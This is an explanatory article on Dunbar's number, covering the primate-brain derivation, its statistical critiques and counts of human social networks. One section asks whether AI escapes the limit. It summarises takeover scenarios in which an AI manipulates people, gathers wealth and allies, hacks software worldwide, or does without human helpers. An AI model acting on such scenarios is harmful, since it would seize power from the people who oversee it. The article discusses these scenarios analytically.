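# Dunbar's number: how many relationships people can keep up, and whether AI escapes the limit

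## What is Dunbar's number, and why might it matter for power?

Dunbar's number is the claim that one person can keep up only about 150 stable relationships. Robin Dunbar, a British anthropologist, reached it by comparing the brains and group sizes of monkeys and apes and extending the trend to humans. The theory behind it, the social brain hypothesis, is that primates evolved large brains to manage life in large, bonded groups. Dunbar proposed in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992) that the number of neurons in the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, limits how many relationships an animal can monitor at once. In *Coevolution of neocortical size, group size and language in humans* (1993), he put the human figure at 147.8, with a wide margin of error. Later writers rounded this to 150.

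In *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health*, Dunbar (2025) counts only relationships that are mutual, have a history, and carry obligation and trust among the 150. He informally describes these as the people you could join uninvited for a drink, without embarrassment, if you ran into them in a bar. This excludes casual acquaintances, but the relationships that count can take little effort to maintain. *Sparing User Time with a Socially-Aware Independent Metaverse Avatar* (2026) gives birthday and holiday greetings as examples of contact that maintains them.

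Researchers call a relationship between two parties a tie. A tie is strong or weak depending on how close the parties are and how often they are in touch. A person's personal network (also called an "ego network" in technical writing) is everyone they have ties with.

### Networks, groups, acquaintances and faces

Popular accounts of Dunbar's number often treat four different quantities as one. Dunbar's claim is mainly about the size of a personal network. In his 1993 paper, he defined the limit as the largest number of individuals with whom an animal can maintain social relationships by personal contact, and added that they need not all live in the same place. A chimpanzee community, for instance, splits up during the day into foraging parties whose membership keeps changing.

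A cohesive group is a set of people who mostly know one another, such as a village or a commune. Dunbar (2020), in *Structure and function in human and primate social networks*, tabulated personal networks and communities of this kind separately and got nearly the same average size, about 154 for personal networks and about 158 for communities. They differ greatly in how many ties they contain. A person with a network of 150 has 150 ties to maintain, while a group of 150 in which everyone knows everyone contains 150 × 149 / 2, or 11,175 ties. In an isolated village, each villager's network is the village, but a city dweller's cousins, colleagues and old school friends may never meet, so that person's network may not be a cohesive group.

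Acquaintances are a looser and larger category. Surveys commonly count two people as acquainted if they know each other by sight or by name, could get in touch, and have had some contact in the past two years, a definition that McCormick, Salganik and Zheng adopted in *How Many People Do You Know?* (2010). They cite an earlier American estimate of 750 acquaintances. In *When Networks Speak Volumes*, Lubbers, Molina and Valenzuela (2019) estimated an average of about 530 in Spain, with large differences between individuals. Neither figure contradicts Dunbar's number, because Dunbar puts a circle of about 500 acquaintances outside the 150. The term "active network" can be confusing, because Dunbar and survey researchers use it differently. Survey researchers mean everyone a person knows and has had contact with in the past two years, as Lubbers, Völker and Bojanowski (2026) explain in *From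 hidden populations to social structure*. Dunbar means the much smaller set of people contacted at least about once a year as part of a continuing relationship.

Recognising someone requires no relationship. Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton (2018), in *How many faces do people know?*, had 25 students spend an hour listing everyone they knew personally whose face they could picture, and another hour listing famous faces. They then showed the students two photographs of each of 3,441 public figures. The students recognised 4.62 times as many of these famous faces as they had recalled, so the researchers multiplied the recall totals by that ratio. This gave an average of about 5,000 known faces per person, with everyone tested falling between 1,000 and 10,000. The sample is small, and the method assumes that the ratio for celebrities also holds for people the students know personally, so only the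 order of magnitude is reliable. *Stability in social networks* (2024) estimates that an average person can put a name to about 1,500 faces. Both figures are many times 150, which suggests that remembering who people are is not what sets the limit.

### The layers, and why researchers count contacts

The 150 relationships differ greatly in closeness. Dunbar divides a personal network into nested circles, or layers, each about three times the size of the one inside it. *Layered Ego Networks in Email Communication* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard values, and the third column below is calculated from them by subtraction.

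| Layer | People, including inner layers | People added | Contact at least | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support clique | about 5 | 5 | weekly | close family |
| Sympathy group | about 15 | 10 | monthly | close friends |
| Affinity group | about 50 | 35 | every six months | other friends, extended family, colleagues |
| Active network | about 150 | 100 | yearly | remaining meaningful relationships |

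The contact rates are the minimums needed to keep a relationship in its layer, not averages. Some studies also find an innermost circle of one or two people inside the support clique.

Phone and email records show how often people are in contact but not how close they feel, so researchers who work from such records use frequency of contact as a stand-in for closeness. This is reasonable because closeness depends on contact as well as prompting it. Dunbar reports that when friends stop meeting often enough, the closeness they feel drops measurably within a few months, and that about three years without contact will turn someone from the inner circles into an acquaintance. People seem to sense this and try to repair the damage, since phone calls that come later than usual last about 50 per cent longer.

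Frequency of contact is still a rough measure of closeness. Lubbers and colleagues point out that people spend far more of an ordinary day with colleagues, neighbours and other parents at the school than with their intimates, and that family ties survive neglect better than friendships do. Fixed frequency thresholds can also fail. Di Cursi and colleagues applied them to the email archive of one public figure who sent or received about 22 messages a day, compared with roughly one a day for the average executive in their comparison set. They found sensible layers only after rescaling the thresholds to that person's habits. Frequency is therefore better for ranking one person's ties than for comparing one person with another.

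### From friends to allies

Dunbar's subject is how groups hold together, and he does not offer a theory of how anyone comes to rule one. But an ally is also someone with whom one has a relationship, and if relationships have a ceiling then perhaps alliances do too. The argument goes like this:

1. Gaining power takes allies. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from a research organisation, observes that even dictators depend on soldiers to use force, on civil servants to carry out decisions and on a broad workforce to keep the economy going. The point holds on a small scale as well. Monkeys and apes form coalitions, sets of individuals who can rely on one another for help, to protect themselves from harassment by the rest of the group.

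2. Personal alliances need upkeep. Among monkeys, the willingness of coalition partners to come to each other's aid seems to rise with the time they spend grooming one another, according to the field studies that Dunbar cites. He makes the same claim about people in the 2020 paper: how likely a friend is to help when it counts depends directly on the time invested in the friendship.

3. Upkeep costs memory, time and attention. An ally has to be remembered, seen and understood well enough to predict what they will do under pressure. People spend these resources very unevenly, with about 40 per cent of their social effort going to the five closest ties and another 20 per cent to the next ten.

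4. So one person can keep only a limited number of personal allies. On Dunbar's figures the ceiling is about 150, and it is a good deal lower if "ally" means someone who would run a serious risk, because willingness to help falls from each layer to the next.

At the rates in the table, contacting five people weekly, ten monthly, 35 twice a year and 100 once a year adds up to 550 contacts a year, or about three every two days. That is a light load, so the effort of keeping up relationships can't depend only on the number of contacts. A conversation that maintains a friendship takes much longer than a greeting. A politician who wanted to contact 1,500 people monthly, the rate for a close friend, would need 18,000 contacts a year, or 49 a day, without accounting for how long each one lasts.

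The conclusion applies only to alliances that depend on a personal tie to the leader. It doesn't limit how many people can obey someone out of habit, for pay or from fear.

### The same argument applied to an AI

The AI systems at issue are language models, which are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to text. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time. An instance is one running copy of the model, and many instances can run at once. Developers can also give a system persistent memory, which is stored information about a user that the system can consult in later conversations.

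Memory, time and attention then limit relationships less. Stored notes take over the work of remembering people. A thousand instances can hold a thousand conversations in the same minute, so time is no longer a single stretch of waking hours. If each instance deals with one person, attention doesn't have to be divided either. A person would struggle to call 49 close friends in one day, but an operator with enough computers could run all 49 conversations at once.

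Parts of this already exist commercially. Companies offer *companion* products, chatbots that act as friends or partners, and these keep memory across sessions, according to *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026). Character.AI, XiaoIce and Replika each have millions of active users, according to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025). *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) reports that Character.AI received 20,000 queries a second in 2024, about a fifth of Google Search's volume. A query is a single request, so this figure shows that the service handles a huge number of conversations in parallel, but not how many of them belong to a lasting relationship.

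De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied how large a group of AI agents can get and still stay cohesive. They ran groups of up to 1,000 agents, all from one model, and repeatedly asked individual agents to choose between two arbitrary options after seeing what the others had chosen. Weaker models never settled on a common choice in groups of 50. The strongest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still followed the majority strongly enough to reach agreement at 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues compare this with Dunbar's number, but their experiment does not measure how many people one AI can have ties with.

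An AI might also have no use for human allies. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove a ruler's dependence on other people, since AI systems could do the work that soldiers and officials do now. Older accounts of AI takeover allow for an AI that works through people and for one that acts without them. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of a system that can manipulate human psychology, amass wealth for itself or for human allies, and hack into software across the world. The number of relationships an AI can keep up matters most in periods or scenarios where it still needs people to do things for it.

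### Where the argument could fail

The cap may not exist, or it may be far from 150. Lubbers and colleagues found published estimates of network size ranging from under 100 into the thousands, depending on the method and on what "knowing someone" meant. If people have no fixed limit, software gains no advantage from lacking one.

People may also have found ways around the limit long ago. The Hutterites, a religious group who farm communally in North America, split a community when it reaches about 150, because peer pressure no longer keeps order above that size and they would rather divide than set up a police force. Most societies have instead stayed together and created formal offices. In the 1993 paper, Dunbar cites work showing that New Guinea villages above roughly that size held together only if they developed formal roles. Similarly, a general commands an army through officers, each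 of whom knows a manageable number of soldiers. If offices and ranks substitute well enough for personal ties, having thousands of direct ties would add less to an AI's power than the comparison with 150 implies.

A third doubt concerns the quality of the AI's ties, since Dunbar's 150 are relationships of mutual obligation. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) grants that long-term memory makes dealing with an AI feel more like friendship than like meeting a stranger, but describes the friendship as one-sided. The company behind an AI companion can also rewrite it overnight. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* recounts cases in which users came back after months or years to what seemed a different entity. Some of them spoke of betrayal, and people rarely feel betrayed by something that meant nothing to them, so a one-sided tie need not be weak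 for the user. Frequency of contact can't settle how much such a tie is worth, because a chatbot that someone opens every evening would pass the contact test for the support clique either way.

Finally, having many ties may not bring power. Influence over what people believe or do can work on one person at a time, but a coalition needs people who act together and can count on one another. If an AI has ties to 1,000 people, those people could have 499,500 ties among themselves, but the AI's separate conversations with them may create none of those ties.

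## Does primate brain size imply a limit of 150?

Dunbar calculated his figure from primate brains before he looked for human groups to compare it with. In a 2021 article for The Conversation, he recalls that the answer seemed low, so he went to the library. That order counts in his favour, because he made the prediction before checking it. But two claims still need separate support: that primate brains imply a number near 150, and that people have about 150 relationships. The second could be true even if the first is wrong.

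### The calculation

An ecological alternative to the social brain hypothesis is that primates evolved large brains to find food, for instance by remembering which trees are in fruit. Dunbar tested both hypotheses in 1992 and found that the relative size of the neocortex varied with group size but not with the ecological variables.

His measure was the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The human neocortex takes up 1,006.5 of the brain's 1,251.8 cubic centimetres. That leaves 245.3 for everything else and gives a ratio of 4.1. Dunbar plotted the average group size of 36 primate genera (a genus is a set of closely related species, such as the baboons) against their ratios, using logarithms of both. The ratio accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in group size. In the 1993 paper, Dunbar gives the line as:

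log₁₀(N) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀(CR)

Here N is the average group size and CR is the neocortex ratio. The human ratio is 4.1, and log₁₀(4.1) is 0.613. Multiplying by 3.389 gives 2.077, and adding 0.093 gives 2.170. The predicted group size is 10 to the power 2.170, or about 148.

The exponent makes this line so steep that a ratio 10 per cent higher would raise the predicted group size by 38 per cent. The human ratio is about 50 per cent above that of any other primate, so the graph has no points between roughly 2.7 and 4.1. At 2.7 the line gives a group of about 36. The other three-quarters of Dunbar's number comes from assuming that the line continues straight across the gap. Dunbar acknowledged that statisticians disapprove of such extrapolation and defended it as exploratory. He gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 100.2 to 231.1. Other measures of neocortex size produced predictions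 from 107.6 to 248.6.

Predicting group size from brain size also requires a theoretical assumption. Dunbar argued that species that needed larger groups evolved a larger neocortex. A living animal can't enlarge its neocortex, so the size of its neocortex limits the size of its group.

### An average used as a ceiling

Dunbar's regression line gives the average group size to expect at a given neocortex ratio rather than a maximum, and many of the genera on his graph lie above it. Similarly, a line relating weight to height gives the average weight of people who are 180 cm tall, but not the most such a person could weigh.

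Dunbar treated the average group size as a limit because he thought it was a better guide than the maximum to what primates can sustain. Primate groups can't shed members one by one as a flock of birds can. They grow until they are big enough to split into two viable groups, so the largest ones on record are close to splitting. This argument is sensible for troops of monkeys but harder to apply to a personal network, which doesn't split in two when it gets too big.

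The graph also plots the number of animals in each group, not the number of relationships. In Cognition and Culture's *Are we sure we can groom beyond Dunbar's number?*, an online debate from 2012, Olivier Morin pointed to Dunbar's later work on grooming cliques, the small sets of animals that groom one another. Beyond a certain point, these cliques stop growing as groups get larger, because big groups form by joining more cliques together. Morin could not see why a line fitted to the sizes of whole groups should predict how many friends a person has.

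### A reanalysis with more species

Species are not independent pieces of evidence. Suppose ten living species inherited both a large neocortex and a habit of living in large groups from one ancestral monkey. A graph would show ten points in agreement, although the combination evolved only once. Treating them as ten separate cases makes the correlation look more certain than it is and can change the slope of the fitted line. Phylogenetic methods correct for this by using the species' family tree to estimate how much resemblance to expect from shared ancestry alone. Dunbar's averaging by genus removes only some of the repetition, because genera also share ancestors.

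Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the extrapolation with these methods and larger datasets, which had neocortex measurements for 71 species and whole-brain measurements for up to 142. They used generalised least squares, which fits a line on the assumption that close relatives depart from it in similar ways. They also used a Bayesian multilevel model, which gives each species its own offset from the line, with similar offsets for relatives, and produces a range of probable values for the prediction. The table shows the human group size that each model predicts, with its 95 per cent interval.

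| Brain measure | Species | Bayesian model | Generalised least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex, allowing for rest of brain | 71 | 69.2 (3.8–292.0) | 16.4 (2.1–127.7) |
| Neocortex ratio | 71 | 108.6 (4.6–520.0) | 42.0 (5.2–336.3) |
| Brain weight, allowing for body weight | 142 | 79.8 (4.1–329.9) | 23.6 (3.2–175.6) |
| Brain volume, allowing for body weight | 126 | 79.1 (4.0–335.4) | 23.8 (3.2–177.8) |

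The estimates run from 69 to 109 with one method and from 16 to 42 with the other. The paper's summary gives the intervals as 4–520 and 2–336, but those combine the lowest and highest bounds from different models. The researchers consider the Bayesian model in the top row the best test, and its interval is about 4 to 292. One of their supplementary analyses gave an estimate of 134.0, not far from Dunbar's figure, with an interval of 7.0 to 583.2.

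Lindenfors and colleagues add that anyone using this kind of analysis to find a ceiling should look at the upper end of the interval, which is above 150 in every model but one. They conclude that this method can't establish a cognitive limit on human groups, which leaves open whether people have one. The lowest estimates aren't believable, since an average community of 16 would be smaller than almost any village. Either the fitted lines are too flat, which is Dunbar's view, or humans don't follow the primate pattern closely enough for any such line to be useful.

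### Dunbar's case for a steeper line

Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a line, assumes that the values on the horizontal axis are exact, but here they are brain measurements, which contain error. That error spreads the points sideways and flattens the fitted line, which then runs too low at the right-hand end of the graph, where humans are. Dunbar had instead used reduced major axis regression, which allows for scatter in both directions and gives a steeper slope. In the 2021 article, he reported that switching from least squares to this method raises the human prediction from 71 to 158 on the same data. *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*, his later and fullest reply, gives the two predictions as 82.4 and 132.0.

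He also argues that primates fall into distinct grades, which are groups of species whose lines have about the same slope but start at different heights. He and the biologist Susanne Shultz identify four grades. A single line drawn through all of them is flatter than the line within any one grade, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Humans belong to the ape grade, whose line predicts 152.2, with an interval of 100.0 to 227.5.

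Both complaints are about real sources of error, and a flat line may well understate the human figure, but the remedies are less convincing. Reduced major axis regression divides the ordinary slope by the correlation coefficient, so the line gets steeper as the points get more scattered, even if the scatter comes from, say, differences in predators or food rather than errors in measuring brains. Lindenfors and colleagues, replying in The Conversation, said that the method over-corrects, and tried it on their own data. It gave 289.8 for all primates, with an interval of 226.0 to 371.6, and 404.1 for monkeys and apes alone, with an interval of 300.6 to 543.3. On the larger dataset, then, Dunbar's preferred method gives intervals that exclude 150.

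The line for apes has a different weakness: Dunbar's graph contains only four genera of apes (gibbons, gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees). He describes the grade as including humans and lists a separate equation for apes alone, so the line appears to have been fitted partly to the human point it is used to predict. His equation for apes alone still gives a close figure, about 140, but four points are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Given the fit he reports, the 95 per cent interval for that slope runs from about 1.8 to 8.1, and over such a long extrapolation, small differences in slope change the prediction a great deal. The anthropologist Dwight Read also thought the 1993 data too mixed for a single line, but he divided the primates by how their troops are organised and got 90, as he explained in the Cognition and Culture debate.

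Dunbar's last statistical objection is that Lindenfors and colleagues used the wrong kind of interval. For an ordinary regression on his own data, he calculates intervals of 25.7 to 245.5 and 56.2 to 121.6. He prefers the narrower one because he wants to predict the human average, not the spread of sizes among human groups. However, each point on the graph is already the average for a whole genus, so the wide interval shows how far a genus's average is likely to fall from the line. Predicting one new species has to account for that uncertainty, and the narrow interval covers only uncertainty about the line's position. The 1993 interval of 100 to 231 is proportionally about as narrow, so it probably understated the uncertainty too.

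He is right that even a wide interval can be wrong. If typical human groups had turned out to have several thousand members, the prediction would have failed.

### Diet, group size and the neocortex

The correlation between primate brain size and group size, on which the limit of 150 rests, is disputed. Alex DeCasien noticed that two studies claimed to support the social brain hypothesis but had opposite results. One found the largest brains in monogamous primates, and the other found them in species where several males and females live and mate together. With James Higham and Scott Williams, she tested social and dietary explanations together on a much larger sample. *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, her account of the 2017 study, reports that body size and diet explained differences in brain size, but group size and mating system did not. Fruit-eaters had larger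 brains than leaf-eaters. Fruit is patchy and often has to be extracted from a protective skin, which may demand more thought, and it also supplies more energy for running a large brain.

Dunbar replies that this study answers a different question. DeCasien and her colleagues asked what explains brain size, whereas he is asking whether brain size limits group size. In his account, diet limits how large a brain an animal can sustain, and the brain then limits how large a group the animal can manage, so it is a mistake to treat diet and group size as competing causes of brain size. He adds that brains could still limit group size even if they grew for reasons unrelated to social life. That is logically correct, so the 2017 result can't refute a cognitive limit by itself. But it does remove a reason for expecting one. If primates did not evolve large brains to handle relationships, it is less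 obvious that brain size would limit group size before anything else does.

Part of the conflict comes from what researchers measure. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 analyses. Measures of social life were associated with the neocortex ratio in all six studies that tested it, but with brain size relative to body size in only seven of fifteen. Six of seven studies linked leaf-eating to a small brain for the animal's body size. Shultz and Dunbar's own analysis likewise linked group size to the neocortex, and fruit-eating to the rest of the brain. This may reconcile the conflicting results, since DeCasien and her colleagues had studied whole brains. But the six neocortex studies are weaker evidence than they appear because, as Lindenfors and colleagues point out, most work on the primate neocortex reuses the same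 brain measurements.

In the same year, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) analysed 128 species and also allowed for the time a species takes to adapt to a new way of life. Diet and mating system were both linked to brain size, and species with more complex social systems had larger brains, as the social brain hypothesis expects. But doubling group size went with a brain about 2.7 per cent smaller over the whole history of the primates, a result that came mainly from lemurs and their relatives. Another reanalysis, *Why big brains?*, found that diet had the most consistent links with the size of both whole brains and separate brain regions, and found some support for a link between sociality and whole-brain size. Grabowski and colleagues studied whole brains, so their result for group size doesn't directly contradict a link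 between group size and the neocortex. But it suggests that brain size may depend more on the kind of society an animal lives in than on the number of animals in it, which is the only social measure in Dunbar's equation.

In *Structural and Cognitive Mechanisms of Group Cohesion in Primates*, Dunbar (2024) used evidence on grooming networks and cognitive abilities to examine how large groups avoid breaking up. Other researchers published commentaries, which Dunbar (2025), in *Unpacking social complexity*, said contained major misunderstandings, mostly about the social brain hypothesis.

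### What culture adds to a brain

Even if brain size perfectly predicted group size in other primates, the relationship might not extend to humans, because humans have tools for managing relationships that monkeys lack. De Ruiter, Weston and Lyon make this objection in *Dunbar's number* (2011), arguing that brain physiology alone cannot explain how people form and manage groups. Their main example is kinship terminology. Someone who can work out that a stranger is a kind of cousin also knows roughly what the two of them owe each other, without remembering any shared past. Drawing on Read's work, Lyon said in the Cognition and Culture debate that Kalahari hunter-gatherers live in residential groups of around 30, but that their kinship terms can connect a society of up to about 800.

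Guillaume Dezecache, who opened that debate, answered that calculating a duty is different from trusting someone. On his reading of the social brain hypothesis, the demanding part of a relationship is *mentalising*, or working out what other people think, want and intend, and a kinship system does not do that for anyone. On this view, the brain still limits close personal bonds but does not fix the size of human societies, since 800 people can evidently cooperate through rules about kin.

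De Ruiter and colleagues also call the definition circular because any bonds beyond 150 don't count as real. That would be a serious fault, but researchers can avoid it by deciding what counts as a relationship before counting.

### Evidence from brain scans

Comparing people with one another avoids extrapolating from other primates to humans. If the brain limits relationships, people with more tissue in the relevant regions should tend to have larger networks. In *Orbital prefrontal cortex volume predicts social network size*, Powell, Lewis and colleagues scanned 40 healthy adults in 2012 and found that those with a larger orbital prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, tended to have larger networks. They found no such link for the upper part of the prefrontal cortex. People with a larger orbital region were also better at mentalising, which accounted for the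 link with network size. Dunbar counts more than a dozen imaging studies of humans and monkeys that link network size to the brain regions involved in understanding others.

People with more of a certain brain tissue tend to know more people. This correlation is the best evidence that brains are linked to how many relationships people keep, and it doesn't depend on the disputed regression. It doesn't establish which causes which, since a busy social life might enlarge the brain regions it exercises. Dunbar describes an experiment in which macaques lived alone for a year and a half and then in company, and the change altered how their brains process reward. He also says the direction of cause is uncertain in studies linking human brain structure to loneliness. Even if the brain does come first, a correlation among individuals doesn't establish a ceiling, and it implies that any limit differs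 from one person to the next.

### What is left of the derivation

Dunbar's strongest remaining argument is that his prediction came true. He says the right test is how close the observed human figure is to the predicted one, and he puts the observed average at 154. But an ordinary regression on his own data gives a range of about 26 to 246 for a new species, so an observed figure of 60 or 200 would also have fit the prediction. He also had several human figures to choose from. In 1993 he found that hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers live in camps of 30 to 50, in clans or villages of 100 to 200, and in tribes of 500 to 2,500, and he matched his prediction to the middle level. He had reasons for that choice, since members of the middle-level groups know one another personally and, at least in New Guinea, call on one another for help in raids. Still, Morin remarked that nobody would have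 denied that human groups of 100 to 200 exist.

The primate evidence makes it reasonable to expect that human relationships take up some cognitive capacity, and that people can probably sustain tens or hundreds of them rather than thousands. It can't distinguish a limit of 150 from one of 70 or 300, or show that there is a sharp limit at all. If people's networks do cluster around 150, counts of those networks establish the number, and the link between brain size and group size in monkeys and apes at most partly explains it.

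## How many relationships do people actually keep up?

The most direct test of Dunbar's number is to count people's relationships. Researchers have used such different rules for who qualifies that their averages range from about seven to about 750. Several counts come out near 150, but some of them depend on choices that favoured that answer.

### Christmas cards and phone calls

In *Social Network Size in Humans*, Hill and Dunbar (2003) counted the people on Christmas-card lists, reasoning that Christmas is the one time of year when people in Western societies try to contact everyone whose relationship they value. Forty-three British households filled in a questionnaire while writing their cards, and added anyone they would have sent a card to but expected to see in person. Households sent an average of 68 cards, with a range from 11 to 149. Many cards went to couples and families, so the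 average network was 153.5 people when everyone in the receiving households was counted. On 22 questionnaires, senders identified the people they actually meant to contact, and the average for those was 124.9.

The first figure is very close to the 147.8 that Dunbar had predicted from primates, but it is a generous count of one person's relationships because it includes children whom the sender may never have met. One person answered for each household, so a couple's list can combine two people's friends. The sample is small and the households varied widely (the standard deviation was 84.5), so the true average for similar households could be anywhere from about 128 to 179.

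In *Calling Dunbar's Numbers*, MacCarron, Kaski and Dunbar (2016) analyzed a far larger dataset, a European phone company's records of the calls that about 6 million customers made in 2007. To exclude casual and business calls, they counted a tie only if each party had called the other at least once. They then kept only the 26,680 customers, fewer than one in 200, who had called 100 or more people. These customers had called 129.9 people on average.

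The average for people with at least 100 contacts can't be below 100. A cut-off made sense because many customers hardly used their phones, so their call records would miss most of their relationships. But the researchers chose 100 because earlier work had put the natural range of networks at about 100 to 250, so the result is not independent evidence for that range. The size of the outermost layer depended heavily on which customers they included. When they repeated the analysis on 301,190 customers who had called between 50 and 99 people, that layer held about 64 people.

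The cut-off has less effect on the inner layers. MacCarron and colleagues used algorithms that sort each customer's contacts into clusters by number of calls. The first algorithm's most common result was four clusters, but only 27 per cent of customers had four, and another 22 per cent had five. The four clusters gave layers of about 4, 11, 30 and 129 people, somewhat smaller than Dunbar's but growing at a similar rate, roughly threefold at each step. A second algorithm most often found two clusters, with 43 people in the inner one. MacCarron and colleagues call finding discrete layers "still a considerable challenge". The records show that people call a few contacts often and most rarely, but the boundaries between layers depend on the algorithm.

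### Twitter replies and Enron emails

In *Validation of Dunbar's number in Twitter conversations*, Gonçalves, Perra and Vespignani (2011) studied replies among 1.7 million Twitter users. For each user, they counted the people the user had replied to and the average number of replies the user sent to each. Replies per contact rose with the number of contacts, peaked at 100 to 200 contacts, and then fell. They concluded that people can keep up at most 100 to 200 stable relationships. The number of contacts with replies in both directions levelled off later, at 200 to 300.

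Both patterns suggest that users run short of attention. But the peak marks the number of contacts at which attention per contact starts to fall, not the number of relationships a user keeps up. A user with 400 contacts could have the same average whether they were close to 150 of them or to 50. Users also have relatives and friends whom they only meet in person, so anyone who kept up 150 relationships on Twitter would probably have more than 150 altogether.

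Work email gives a smaller figure. Di Cursi and colleagues analysed the mailboxes of 158 people, mostly senior managers, at the energy company Enron, using emails released by US regulators. They counted a relationship as active if it had lasted at least six months and included at least two messages, one of them in the year under study. They found layers of about 5, 15 and 50 people, plus an extra innermost layer of about three. No layer came near 150, although Jmail, an archive of one person's email, did reach that size. They suggest that work email captures regular working relationships and misses much of a person's wider network.

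That is plausible, but their choice of mailboxes may also have contributed. The layer sizes come from only 30 of the 156 users active in 2001, those with five circles, which was the most common pattern that year. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2024), in *Social Isolation, Digital Connection*, applied the same clustering algorithm to Twitter users. Those with five circles had about 50 or 60 active ties, while those with eight had roughly 150 to 200. If the same holds for email, some Enron managers with more than five circles had networks larger than 50.

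### The scale-up method

Phone and email records miss relationships that people keep up in other ways. Surveys can cover them all, but hardly anyone can list everyone they know. The scale-up method instead asks people how many members they know of small groups whose size is already known, such as people with a particular first name. If 1 in 1,000 people has that name, and respondents know an average of 0.5 people with it, then they know about 500 people on average, assuming their acquaintances are typical of the population.

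The "half a person" comes from averaging over many names. Twenty names that each belong to 1 in 1,000 people together cover 2 per cent of the population. Someone who knows ten people with those names therefore knows about 10 / 0.02, or 500, people in total. Someone who knew only 150 people would typically know three with those names.

The method makes three assumptions, and Lubbers and colleagues describe how each can fail. It assumes that people mix evenly with the groups asked about, but social life is segregated by age, class and ethnicity. It assumes that respondents know who belongs to each group, but you may not know that a colleague has diabetes. And it assumes that they remember everyone who qualifies, but people tend to undercount large groups. McCormick and colleagues recommended asking about fairly rare first names, which helps with all three problems. The biases of different names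 can cancel out in a well-chosen set, a name is one of the first things people learn about each other, and people with a rare name are easier to recall in full than people with a common one.

Peter Killworth, Russell Bernard and Christopher McCarty helped invent the method. In *Comparing two methods for estimating network size* (2001), McCarty, Killworth and colleagues tried it on a national sample of Americans. They compared it with the summation method, which asks how many relatives, co-workers and so on a person knows and adds up the answers. Both gave an average of about 291, which Gonçalves and colleagues note is roughly twice Dunbar's figure. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods rely on respondents' memories and could be wrong in the same direction.

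Other estimates of the average number of acquaintances are higher still, at about 750 in the United States and 530 in Spain. The Spanish figure comes from a survey that asked 2,468 people about 24 groups. The gap may exist because McCarty and colleagues' figure of 291 is too low. They asked about groups such as diabetics, and respondents can easily be unaware that someone they know has diabetes.

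### What counts as a tie

These larger figures count acquaintances, and the number depends on the definition even within a single study. Hill and Dunbar take two figures from a 1984 study by Killworth, Bernard and McCarty: about 250 people in a total network, and 134 people whom someone felt able to ask for a favour. At the low end, *Personality Traits Predict Social Network Size in Older Adults* (Rollings, Micheletta and colleagues, 2022) used a survey that asked people in England how many of their children, other relatives and friends they felt close to. The average was 7.3.

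| Rule for counting someone | Sample | Average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent feels close to them | 5,202 English adults over 50 | 7 | Rollings and colleagues |
| Household means to contact them at Christmas | 22 British households | 125 | Hill and Dunbar |
| Each has phoned the other within a year | 26,680 customers with 100 or more contacts | 130 | MacCarron and colleagues |
| Respondent knows them and has had contact within two years | US national sample | 291 | McCarty and colleagues |

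The figure of 150 depends partly on counting only people contacted at least once a year. Requiring contact every six months would give a smaller number, and allowing two years would give a larger one. The one-year total is only special if contact drops off sharply around that point. The cutoff doesn't produce 150 by itself, though, since Hill and Dunbar's households could have turned out to write to 40 people or 600.

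Hill and Dunbar did look for such breaks. After allowing for distance and for contact at work, they found them at about 7, 20 and 35 people, with possible ones at 70 and 100. They suggest that the last two may be artefacts of requiring contact at least once a year. That requirement also excluded people whom the household contacted less often, so the data can't show a break at 150.

Excluding people from the sample can predetermine the result more directly. Cekini and colleagues started with 1,627 regular Twitter users and removed 341 of them, about a fifth, as outliers. Some had more than 500 active ties, which the researchers considered extremely large compared with earlier work. They were studying changes over time, and a few enormous networks could have distorted the averages. But studies that discard unusually large networks can't show that such networks are rare.

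### How much people differ

In Live Science's *Are humans limited to 150 friends?*, Dunbar says that 150 is an average and not a strict limit on how many relationships an individual can maintain. The spread was wide in the Christmas-card study, where networks of 70 or 240 people were within about one standard deviation of the average. The older adults in Rollings and colleagues' study had between 0 and 79 close ties.

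Personality explains some of this variation. Rollings and colleagues found that more extraverted and more agreeable people reported more close ties. But these traits did not predict whose network would grow or shrink over 14 years among the 1,511 people whose change they could measure. The average network hardly changed, although individual networks shrank by as many as 62 people or grew by as many as 36. Some of the variation probably comes from how people interpret the question, since an outgoing person may be readier to call a relationship close.

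Li, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers*, asked 906 people online what share of their social energy went to each part of their network. On average, respondents said they gave 58 per cent to their five closest relationships, 25 per cent to the next ten and 17 per cent to the remaining 135. That is nearly 12 per cent for each of the closest five and about an eighth of 1 per cent for each of the last 135. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points for the closest five. Dunbar's own estimate is less lopsided, with 40 per cent going to the closest five.

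This is evidence about how people see their own effort. It can't confirm the layers, because participants had first read that people can maintain only about 150 relationships, along with a description of each circle. They also answered in late April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people were seeing less of their wider circle than usual.

Extraverts did not report spreading their energy more widely than introverts. Li and colleagues suggest that extraverts may put in more energy overall but divide it in the same proportions. If so, personality could affect how many relationships a person keeps up without changing how unevenly they divide their energy among them.

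### Have social media made networks larger?

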